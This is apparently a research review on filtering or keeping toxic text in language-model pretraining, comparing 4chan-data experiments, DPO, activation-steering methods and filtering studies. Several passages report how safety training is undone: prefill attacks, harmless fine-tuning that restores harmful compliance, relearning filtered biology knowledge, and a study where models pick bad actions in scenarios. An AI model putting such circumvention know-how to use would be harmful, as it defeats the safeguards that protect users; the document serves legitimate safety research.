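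The team did not report how often the steered models mentioned the group in the prompt, and did not have people rate the text. Human ratings would also help interpret the lowest scores. Under strong steering, the 10% model scored only 2.63 on ToxiGen, but its loss was 3.23, so some of its text may have been too garbled to be insulting.

### Fine-tuning and DPO at different shares of 4chan text

The steered models became less toxic as the 4chan share rose to 10%, and more toxic after that. On ToxiGen, this happened at all three steering strengths. Beyond 10%, the steered models were still less toxic than the steered C4-only model. Without steering, toxicity rose as the 4chan share increased to 20%.

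Li and colleagues call 10% a "sweet spot" for models and datasets of this size, and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. But they compare the models at equal steering strength, and report the loss after steering only for the 0% and 10% models. If the models were compared at equal loss, toxicity might be lowest at a different percentage.

The post-training results do include the loss for every share up to 20%:

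| 4chan share | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuning, loss | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

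In all four columns, the toxicity scores fall and then rise as the share of 4chan posts increases, with the lowest score at 10% or 15%. The differences between those two shares are too small to say which is better.

The DPO results are the strongest evidence in the study. After DPO, the 5% model was less toxic than the C4-only model on both tests and had a slightly lower loss, so comparing the two requires no interpolation. The 10% model's score on RealToxicityPrompts was 56% below the C4-only model's, and its loss was only 0.02 higher, the same gap as before any correction.

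Supervised fine-tuning helped much less. After it, the 10% model was 1.65 points less toxic than the C4-only model on ToxiGen and 2.22 points less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Fine-tuning removed more toxicity from the 10% model, about 20 points on RealToxicityPrompts compared with 3 from the C4-only model, but most of that only cancelled the 15 points that the 4chan text had added.

Under DPO, the advantage is also larger on RealToxicityPrompts than on ToxiGen, while under ITI it is larger on ToxiGen. Whatever explains ITI's success on ToxiGen, such as the choice of probe data, does not explain the DPO result.

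DPO did surprisingly little for the C4-only model. Its RealToxicityPrompts score was 31.15 with no correction, 29.67 after DPO and 28.00 after fine-tuning. The large gap in favour of 4chan text is therefore partly due to DPO's weak effect on this baseline. The gap might have been much smaller if another preference dataset or different settings had worked better on the C4-only model. Still, the score also fell from the 5% model to the 10% model, so the trend doesn't depend on the C4-only model alone.

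### How the method compares with labelling

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with MEDA and INST, the two methods that label toxic text during pretraining. MEDA scored 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.71. INST scored 18.99 and 30.09, with a loss of 2.73. The 10% model under weak steering was less toxic than either method on both tests and had a lower loss.

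The paper also describes this weakly steered model as the least toxic of all the alternatives, with the lowest loss. It was better on both measures than labelling, fine-tuning and DPO on the clean data. But the prompted and weakly steered versions of the C4-only model had lower losses, of 2.62 and 2.63, and the strongly steered version had a lower toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts.

The labelling methods also performed much worse on RealToxicityPrompts here than in Prabhumoye and colleagues' original experiment, where INST cut the toxicity probability by 61%. The difference may be due to the composition of the corpus. The team does not report including 4chan posts in the labelled corpus, and if they labelled only C4, very few documents would have received the toxic label. Attribute tokens probably had the same weakness in GPT-2.

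A fairer test would compare two models trained on the same mixture of C4 and 4chan text, one with labels and one without. The result would show whether a developer who keeps toxic text should label it, which matters more in practice than whether adding 4chan text works better than labeling clean data.

### The argument for adding toxic text

The case that Li and colleagues make rests on three premises:

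1. A model that reads more toxic text forms a clearer direction for toxicity.
2. A clearer direction lets a developer remove toxicity with less damage to other abilities.
3. The advantage carries over to the models and post-training that developers use in practice.

The corrected models could be less toxic for some reason other than a clearer direction, even if the first two premises were false. The third premise matters most to anyone deciding whether to filter a corpus.

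### Evidence for a clearer direction

The direct evidence is that probe accuracy is slightly higher in the 25% model than in the C4-only model, but probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement. Weak steering provides indirect support. It lowers toxicity by 33 points while raising loss by 0.03, so it evidently acts on something closely connected to toxic output.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models always need to train on unwanted text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford removed medical content from educational web text, either as whole documents or as single tokens, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. Probes trained to separate medical tokens from others did only slightly worse on these models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew.

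Rathi and Radford cite the 4chan study and argue that the two results are compatible. A model trained without medical text can recognise medicine simply because the words are unfamiliar. Toxicity is harder to recognise because most of the words still appear in harmless sentences in the filtered training data, so the model has to distinguish abusive uses from harmless ones.

Their own follow-up test supports this explanation. Probes on the filtered models performed poorly at separating neurology text from infectious disease text. Both were unfamiliar to these models, so novelty could no longer distinguish them. Telling a joke from an insult is probably closer to this task, which makes the first premise more plausible for toxicity than for medicine. But the improvement with model size is still a reason not to assume that results from small models apply to large ones.

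### From a clear direction to cheaper steering

The team reported probe accuracy for the 25% 4chan model but steered loss for the 10% model, so the results don't show whether the models with the most accurate probes also had the lowest loss after steering.

The models kept getting better at detecting toxicity up to 25% 4chan text, but their toxicity under steering began to rise after 10%. This suggests that how well steering works depends on more than how clearly a model represents toxicity. More 4chan text likely makes toxicity easier to target but also leaves more of it to remove. The first effect is probably larger up to about 10%, after which the second outweighs it.

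Prompting and DPO also worked better on the 10% model, and neither uses a direction from a probe. The benefit might therefore come from something broader than a linear direction, such as a better ability to recognize abusive text. DPO may still act through a toxicity direction inside the model, as research on GPT-2 suggests, but the study did not examine the models' internals after DPO.

A different explanation is that the model learned to tell its two sources apart. Posts from 4chan have a distinctive style, and the model may associate most of its toxic language with that style. A formal prompt or a small change to the activations could then shift its output back towards ordinary web text. In that case, the benefit would depend on the toxic text coming from one recognisable source, and a corpus with the same amount of toxicity spread over many websites might not provide it.

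This can't be the whole explanation, because steering did more than bring toxicity back down to the level of a model trained on ordinary web text. With weak steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 16.25 on ToxiGen, far below the 41.40 of the unsteered C4-only model. But it could account for part of the effect. Researchers could check by adding toxic text from varied sources, or by adding civil forum posts and testing whether steering still improves.

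### Ordinary post-training and larger models

Li and colleagues describe their result as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but their conclusion is more careful and treats the choice of data as something to test case by case. Their evidence supports only the more careful claim, because the models are small and lightly trained. Merullo and colleagues' work on factual relations suggests that a model trained for much longer might form a clear direction from the small amount of toxic text left after filtering.

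The small number of training runs is another limitation. The team trained two models on each mixture, compared with one in most of the filtering experiments. The steering curve has error bars of one standard deviation, but a standard deviation from two runs is unreliable, and the results tables give no error estimates. Adding 4chan text beat training on C4 alone at every share from 5% to 20% in all four post-training comparisons, which is the best evidence that the benefit isn't due to chance. However, these comparisons all use the same C4-only baseline, so an unlucky pair of baseline runs would affect every one.

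The study also measures toxicity only with Perspective. A second classifier would be easy to add, and in the IF-Guide experiment the reduction in toxicity looked much smaller when measured with one. It could show that the 10% model has mainly become better at avoiding the overt rudeness that Perspective detects.

DPO on UltraFeedback is closer to what developers do than ITI is, but lower toxicity after such training does not mean the model is safer in other ways. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used the same preference dataset on a different OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, which had already been fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. DPO reduced its refusal rate by an average of 32 percentage points across three tests.

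Their main finding matches an odd pattern in the 4chan results, where the effect was small after fine-tuning but large after DPO. They made six copies of a partly trained model and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. All six then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. One source was ordinary educational web text, and another was safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

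After fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. DPO then lowered refusals by 24 points in the copy pretrained on safety text, compared with 32 points without that text, a difference of 8.2 points (standard deviation 0.9 over three seeds). So pretraining text can have an effect that does not show after fine-tuning but changes how a model responds to the next stage of training.

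Lu and colleagues' result makes it less likely that the gap between fine-tuning and DPO in the 4chan study is a fluke. It is weaker support for using raw 4chan posts, because the safety text showed the model what was wrong with each unsafe answer, and Lu and colleagues measured refusals instead of toxicity. The effect also appeared only when the safety text came at the end of pretraining, and it almost disappeared when that text was a tiny fraction of the training data. Li and colleagues did not test whether the position of the 4chan text matters.

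Nobody has tested whether the 10% model's low toxicity after DPO would last. DPO leaves much of the toxic capability in place, so a model that has learned more toxic language may have more of it to recover if a user trains it further.

### Replications and related experiments

Li and colleagues published the study at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. As of early October 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication, which would require training models on different shares of toxic text, correcting them in the same way and comparing their toxicity. Several later papers cite the result, and some test related ideas on other kinds of unwanted text.

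The closest parallel is *Alignment Pretraining*, which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. It added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, about 1% of the training text, and then tested the models on thousands of scenarios that offered a good and a bad action. The base model trained on the extra documents chose the bad action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning and DPO, the model with the extra documents chose it less often than the ordinary one, 27% of the time compared with 35%. A model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed chose it 31% of the time after the same steps.

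This is the same reversal at a larger scale, and the paper suggests that the mechanism Li and colleagues proposed may explain it. But the team trained only one model per condition. The model with the extra documents also began to improve early in the last phase of pretraining, before any post-training and while it was still being trained on text about bad behaviour. The team could not explain this early improvement, but it means that some of the reversal may have nothing to do with post-training.

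Timing also mattered. When the team added the same kind of documents only in that last phase, about a tenth of the training, the model chose the bad action 45% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. If toxicity behaves the same way, toxic text might help when spread through pretraining, but a developer who added 4chan posts only near the end to save money could end up with a worse model.

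Training on documents about AI systems that behave well worked far better than training on documents about systems that behave badly. After training on the good examples and post-training, a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model with the same prompt. Many of the good examples describe a system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model still learns what the harmful action looks like. For toxicity, the equivalent might be text in which people respond well to abuse. The 4chan study didn't test such text, so it can't show that raw toxic posts are the best way to teach a model about toxicity.

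Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes later control harder. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, with three random seeds. The outcome depended on how they had filtered the pretraining text:

| Pretraining text | Result of refusal training |
|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced by a blank marker | refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals |
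| Medical tokens visible but left out of the loss | refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model |
| Medical documents removed | refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones |

After document filtering, the model could no longer apply the refusal to the right questions, which fits the worry behind the 4chan study. But the success after token replacement shows that a model can be easier to control without having read the unwanted text. Familiarity may again explain this, because the model could simply refuse everything unfamiliar. That rule works for medicine but would not work for insults made of ordinary words.

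*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at Tsinghua University, cites the 4chan study for the view that unsafe text helps a model separate safe behaviour from unsafe. Its own experiments are about attacks on safety training. The team built an artificial world of invented drug effects and treated statements as harmful only if they started from an injury and named a drug that causes it. Even when those statements were removed from pretraining and the model then had safety training, attackers who supplied the start of an answer got harmful answers in 31% of cases, because the model could infer them by reversing the harmless statements about side effects.

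Removing the side effects as well brought the attacks' success rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. The best model was trained on text that kept the side effects and added a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each passage. The same attacks succeeded against it in 8% of cases, and its accuracy was 75%. Like the 4chan study, this is evidence against relying on deletion alone. But the best model's training text left out the directly harmful statements, so the result is better evidence for labelling text than for simply adding more of what a developer wants to prevent.

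## Filtering harmful web text at larger scale and then aligning the model

The models in the 4chan study were small and were post-trained on general instructions and preferences. Most developers also train a model to refuse harmful requests. If filtering still helps after this safety training, the case for keeping toxic text is weaker. Larger experiments have tested whether it does, but they filter many kinds of harmful text, such as fraud and hacking instructions, not only insults.

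The experiments below measure harmful compliance or dangerous knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about toxic language. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, usually as judged by another model. Researchers test dangerous knowledge with exam questions on a sensitive subject. Toxicity is separate from both, since a model can write a fraudulent email in civil language or insult a user while refusing to help.

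### Scoring and rewriting web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They first scored the web text for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini scored a sample as a reference. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the rest, and each text received the higher of the two scores.

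Taking the higher of the two final classifiers' scores catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. A model that the team tested and rejected made this kind of mistake when it gave a score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. One of the final classifiers was trained partly on 4chan posts, ToxiGen statements and toxic online comments, so the scale covers toxic language along with many other harms.

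What happened to a text depended on its score:

| Score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 | kept unchanged |
| 1 to 3 | rewritten by a language model to add context and explain the risks |
| 4 or 5 | turned into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and into articles that explain the ethical problem |

The rewriting produced over 100 billion tokens. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The original was a factual caption, not abusive text, and the opening of the new version omits the place and year. Such rewriting may therefore remove facts along with harmful content.

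### What each treatment achieved

Every model received the same post-training on general conversations and two safety datasets. Maini and colleagues report that all the models then complied with almost no harmful requests, whether or not the team had filtered their pretraining text.

The differences appeared after the team fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, and repeated the safety tests. Earlier work had shown that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The table gives the compliance rate after this fine-tuning. From the third row on, each row adds one treatment to the row above it.

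| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance | Mean of nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | not given |
| Ethical articles added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% | not given |

The model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. Their reasoning is similar to the argument for adding 4chan posts to pretraining data.

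The explanation doesn't quite fit the team's results. Right after safety training, the model trained on safe text refused harmful requests about as well as the others, so it had learned how to respond. If its pretraining caused the problem, it must have made the refusals easier to lose. The team did not test why that would happen. They also appear to have trained only one model for each row, so a gap of 5 points could be due to chance.

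The later rows are more convincing, because each added treatment lowered compliance further. But the team never added the same material to unfiltered text, so we can't tell whether deleting the harmful originals contributed anything. The refusal dialogues also resemble safety training, so part of the benefit may come from training on far more refusals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding examples of good behaviour worked without any special filtering of the other text, which suggests that deletion may be unnecessary here too.

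Filtering barely reduced the model's general ability in this experiment, whereas DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter seriously harmed it. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The web pages came from a collection already selected for educational value, so the filter probably had less to remove.

### Warning tags and how they steer

The tags are an early-training version of the labels in INST and MEDA. The program inserts a special warning token at random positions in each harmful passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never inserts it in safe text. Maini and colleagues describe adding the tags to the harmful passages, so the most robust model in the table seems to have been trained on harmful text, unlike the model trained on safe text.

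A developer can use the tag to steer the model with a method called Safe Beam Search:

1. The program keeps several partial answers and extends each with likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, it checks how probable the warning tag would be as the next token.
3. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the answers that the model considers most likely, and repeats the process.

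Suppose four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01. The program drops the first two and chooses between the others by ordinary likelihood. It always discards half, so it drops two harmless candidates when all four are harmless and keeps two harmful ones when all four are harmful.

The team argues that the tags have to be present during pretraining. Compliance after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30% when the tags were introduced only in post-training, compared with about 8% when they were in the pretraining text. But the first model had ordinary pretraining, while the second also seems to have been pretrained on the rewritten text, refusals and ethical articles. Those treatments alone lowered compliance to 20.0%, so the drop from 20% to 8% is a fairer estimate of the tags' effect, and some of that drop is probably due to the search method.

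### When the treatment should start

Most of the same team then asked when in pretraining these treatments should begin. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They trained each model on only safe text until they switched to the treated text, either at the very start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

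The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat refusals | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe of the four. Sam and colleagues say this agrees with earlier findings about filtering. However, none of their four models was trained on the unfiltered text, so the experiment shows that the treatments are better than deletion alone but can't confirm that deletion is worse than leaving the text unfiltered.

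The team also trained probes to separate safe from harmful web text using the models' last-layer activations. The probes did better the earlier the treatment began, and the effect was largest with the warning tags. The model with the clearest separation was also the safest under Safe Beam Search, except against the optimised prompts. This supports one step in the argument for toxic pretraining text, that a clearer representation makes steering more effective. But the same model was not the safest with ordinary sampling, so the clear representation helped mainly when the steering method used it.

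Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it trains on safety material. Their design can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, because a model that starts on the treated mixture earlier also trains on more of it. A model that starts at 0% of pretraining trains on the mixture for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. The team concludes that timing matters because more treated text did not always make a model safer. But a moderate amount could also be better than a large one, regardless of when it is introduced. The error bands reported for ordinary sampling come from repeated sampling of answers, so they don't show how much results would vary between pretraining runs.

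The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that safety text can help even at the very end of pretraining. They also found the effect in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and when they replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on two other tasks. They did not test starting early, so their results don't contradict the advantage of early tags.

Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy was 37.2% with treatment from the start and 36.1% with safe text throughout. Most of the difference comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. This may be because the rewritten pages preserve facts that deletion loses, but the evidence is mixed. In the earlier experiment, the model trained on safe text scored slightly higher on TriviaQA than the fully treated one (34.6% against 33.3%).

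### Filtering out a body of knowledge

Filtering has a much clearer benefit when it is meant to keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a public benchmark of less sensitive questions as a stand-in for truly dangerous material.

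The filter first looks for documents with at least two terms from a list of technical words. More than 90% of documents have fewer and pass without further checks. A small classifier can then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that the word list catches, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Running the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

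Ignorance was hard to measure because a program that always chose the longest answer would score 46% on the full benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The table compares the unfiltered model with one whose filter used the classifier in the last phase of training.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
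|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, shortcuts removed | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| MMLU, general exam | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| LAMBADA, word prediction | 51.9% | 54.1% |

The filtered model still scores above chance on the biology questions, but this may come from comparing the answer options rather than from knowledge. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the test that does not show all the options together.

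The team continued training the models on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subjects, and the filtered models resisted relearning the material far longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations harmful text produces. It did about as well as filtering at first, but fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid its effect, while the effect of filtering remained unchanged.

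Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the missing information. The filtered models could use a passage containing the answer about as readily as the unfiltered model could. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, neither method withstood further training combined with such a passage in the prompt, even when both were used together.

### Removing single tokens

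Removing whole documents also discards the harmless sentences in them. Rathi and Radford compared this with filtering individual tokens, using medicine as the unwanted subject. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering preserved more of the model's ability in biology, a closely related subject they wanted to keep.

Filtering out medical text became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens replaced by a blank marker predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, that fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

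How hard the filtering was to undo also depended heavily on the method. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one, and compared them with a model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. At the largest size, the model with blank markers needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the unlearned model, while the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Filtering is therefore not always hard to reverse, and a filter that misses much of a subject may offer little more protection than unlearning.

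Their refusal training showed that a developer can still align a model after token removal, at least when the model only has to refuse everything in the filtered subject. Toxic language needs finer control because a moderator's question about a slur, a quotation in a news report and an insult to the user may contain the same words but need different responses. A blanket refusal would be easy to teach but would make the model much less useful for discussing racism.

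Label errors could also be a bigger problem for toxicity. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more text, but with a toxicity classifier, it would also remove more harmless text by and about minority groups.

### Knowledge and propensity

The same kind of filtering produced very different results for biology and for compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two instruction-trained, 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. They tried several ways of getting the models to comply with 250 harmful requests.

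Filtering made the model only slightly harder to corrupt by further training on harmful answers, while Maini and colleagues found that the filtered model was slightly worse after mathematics fine-tuning. These small differences in opposite directions suggest that filtering alone has little lasting effect on compliance. Filtering also made the model considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

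O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against propensities, or tendencies to respond in a certain way, such as toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can't state a technical fact it has never encountered and can't infer, but it can be rude with only ordinary language and a reason to use it in a hostile way.

This would explain why the 4chan study and *Safety Pretraining* found that exposure to bad text helped, while the biology filter worked so well. The comparison is loose, because the biology models were four times as large, had a different filter and received no instruction training. The judge in the compliance test scored both whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer was correct and specific, so the test does not measure propensity alone.

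The hypothesis can't mean that filtering has no effect on propensities. DeepMind's filter roughly halved the toxicity probability on toxic prompts, and it did so in a base model with no other correction. The claim has to be about how long the effect lasts, or whether it adds anything once a model has had safety training. On this reading, it makes two predictions:

- A model that has never read about a technical subject should need a lot of text to learn it, while a model that has read little toxic text should become toxic after a few examples.
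- After the same safety training, models with filtered and unfiltered toxic text should be about equally toxic, and harmless fine-tuning should bring toxicity back in both.

The biology experiments agree with the first half of the first prediction, and the weakness to example prompts fits the second half, if compliance behaves like toxicity. None of these studies tested the second prediction with toxicity scores. The closest evidence is from the 4chan experiments, where toxicity after DPO was lower in the model trained with 10% 4chan text than in the one trained without it. This effect is stronger than the hypothesis predicts, because the hypothesis would explain why filtering doesn't help, but not why adding toxic text would.

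Comparing rewriting with deletion is another way to check the distinction between compliance and knowledge. For compliance, Maini and colleagues got better results from rewriting harmful text than from deleting it. If knowledge works differently, rewriting should do worse than deletion at removing it, because a polite version can still contain the dangerous fact. Li and colleagues found this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, attackers obtained harmful answers in 62% of cases from the model trained on rewritten text, compared with 43% from the model trained with the harmful statements deleted.

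The 43% also shows a limit to removing knowledge by deleting text, since the model could still infer the deleted statements from harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis covers only knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. It gives no reason to expect the model not to know facts that the rest of the text implies.

The difference between knowledge and propensity may also be one of degree, since a prompt can supply some of either after filtering. Filtered biology models could use facts from a passage in the prompt, and the model filtered for harmful text could copy harmful behaviour from examples there. But a few examples can convey most of a hostile style, while a whole technical field doesn't fit in a prompt.

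If so, some toxic language should behave more like knowledge. Users of 4chan's /pol/ board have coded antisemitic terms that a model could hardly invent. A model that has never read them can't use them until someone supplies them, and it may also fail to recognise them. Filtering might therefore remove this vocabulary permanently while doing little to reduce ordinary insults. An overall toxicity score wouldn't show the difference, particularly since Perspective often misses coded hate.

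To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could use a single corpus to train one model without a technical subject, another without toxic language, and a third on everything. After giving all three the same safety training, they could measure how much text on the missing subject, or how much toxic text, each filtered model needs to match the unfiltered one. The hypothesis would be wrong if the model filtered for toxicity stayed less toxic through as much further training as the other filtered model needed to learn its missing subject. It would also be doubtful if the model filtered for technical knowledge caught up after a handful of examples, unless the remaining text already implied the missing facts.

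## Newer steering methods on models trained on ordinary data

Adding toxic text to pretraining is only worthwhile if steering works badly without it. The 4chan study used ITI, a 2023 method, and found that it worked much better on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Later methods remove most of the measured toxicity from models trained on ordinary data. At best, toxic pretraining data could reduce the remaining toxicity, the loss of ability that steering causes, and the number of prompts on which steering fails.

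### Steering only where the text looks toxic

ITI pushes as hard on a recipe as on an insult, so it can damage text that needed no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that sets the strength separately for each token. If t is a token's activation vector and T(t) is what an existing steering method would turn it into, the program uses

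t′ = (1 − h(t)) · t + h(t) · T(t), with h(t) = σ(θ·t + b)

The gate h is a probe that outputs a value between 0 and 1, estimating how closely a token's activations resemble those of toxic text. If full steering would move the activations by 10 units, gated steering moves them by 9 units for a token with h = 0.9 and by 0.5 units for a token with h = 0.05.

The team fitted one gate per layer using 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, then added the gates to ITI and LinEAS. LinEAS learns a scaling factor and a shift for each activation, so that activations from toxic sentences are distributed like those from civil ones. The test prompts came from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set designed to provoke toxic output. An open classifier based on the RoBERTa language model scored the continuations. For each method, the team chose the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity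 on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity | Perplexity | Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | Perplexity | Qwen 2.5 7B, toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 13.65 | 18.5% | 14.81 | 29.4% | 10.66 |
| ITI | 16.5% | 13.95 | 7.0% | 14.98 | 18.8% | 11.00 |
| ITI with gate | 11.8% | 14.10 | 3.2% | 14.90 | 13.8% | 11.09 |
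| LinEAS | 9.8% | 13.95 | 6.5% | 14.78 | 15.6% | 11.04 |
| LinEAS with gate | 4.0% | 14.32 | 2.3% | 15.48 | 12.8% | 11.09 |

The gate helped both methods on all three models. *GAPS* later tested the gate on two newer models and also found that it gave lower perplexity than ungated steering at the same toxicity.

Wikipedia is an easy test for a gated method, though, because the gate should stay nearly closed on such text. Any damage is more likely to appear in what the model writes after a toxic prompt, which the table doesn't cover. In a demonstration that used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity, one gated model continued a story about a banana-loving monkey with garbled text about numbers and files.

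The gate works only if the model's activations separate toxic text from harmless text, and toxic pretraining data is supposed to improve that separation. If the probe does no better than chance, h stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the steering. But 64 sentences were enough to fit a useful gate on models trained on ordinary data, so these models evidently already have a usable representation of toxicity.

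*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits steering to a fixed share of tokens. The method is more likely to steer a token if that token's activations, or those of recent tokens, have drifted away from the desired direction. Its advantage over other methods that steered the same share of tokens was largest when that share was small.

### Steering as a control problem

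A push in one layer passes through all the later layers, which may amplify it or cancel it out. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, plan the pushes with this in mind. Their method, A-LQR, prepares them in four steps:

1. For each layer k, the program subtracts the average activations for toxic prompts from the average for benign ones. The difference has length μ_k and direction v_k.
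2. It sets a target β_k = λμ_k for how far the activations should lie along v_k. The developer chooses λ.
3. It approximates each layer by a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output.
4. A standard control algorithm, the linear quadratic regulator, works backwards from the last layer. It finds a matrix K_k for each layer that balances missing the targets against making large pushes.

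While the model writes, the program adds this to the latest token's activations z_k:

u_k = (β_k − v_k·z_k) K_k v_k

If the target is 4 and the activations are at 1, the push is 3 times K_k v_k. If they are at 3.5, it is half of K_k v_k. K_k and v_k are both fixed in advance, so K_k v_k is a fixed vector. The method therefore still pushes along one direction per layer, but the strength of the push depends on how far the activations are from the target.

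The table combines results on RealToxicityPrompts with results on Jigsaw's online comments, for which the team reused the directions from RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity is the share of continuations that the RoBERTa classifier marks as toxic. Perplexity is computed on the model's own output using another language model.

| Model | Prompts | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
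|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Jigsaw | 8.42% | 0.06% | 17.88 | 21.07 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Jigsaw | 5.92% | 0.58% | 17.20 | 19.47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RealToxicityPrompts | 4.40% | 0.04% | 8.89 | 11.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RealToxicityPrompts | 3.40% | 0.12% | 8.96 | 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | RealToxicityPrompts | 5.14% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RealToxicityPrompts | 3.72% | 0.22% | 8.61 | 8.83 |
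| Llama-3.1-70B | RealToxicityPrompts | 5.64% | 1.12% | 7.65 | 7.89 |

On the Jigsaw prompts, nearly all the detected toxicity disappeared, but perplexity rose by 18% in the Llama model and 13% in the Qwen model. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR's output was less toxic and had lower perplexity than ITI's, which was toxic in 0.64% of continuations and had a perplexity of 9.39. A-LQR also left MMLU accuracy unchanged, while ITI lowered it by about 4 points, but A-LQR's output was slightly less varied.

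Skifstad and colleagues report a 30-fold to more than 50-fold reduction in toxicity across all models, but their figures show a 17-fold reduction for Qwen2.5-32B and only a 5-fold reduction for Llama-3.1-70B. They can't explain why perplexity more than doubled in Qwen2.5-3B on RealToxicityPrompts. Another method in their comparison, Mean-AcT, cut Llama-3-8B's toxicity from 5.14% to 0.72% but did not reduce Qwen2.5-14B's, which went from 3.26% to 3.64%.

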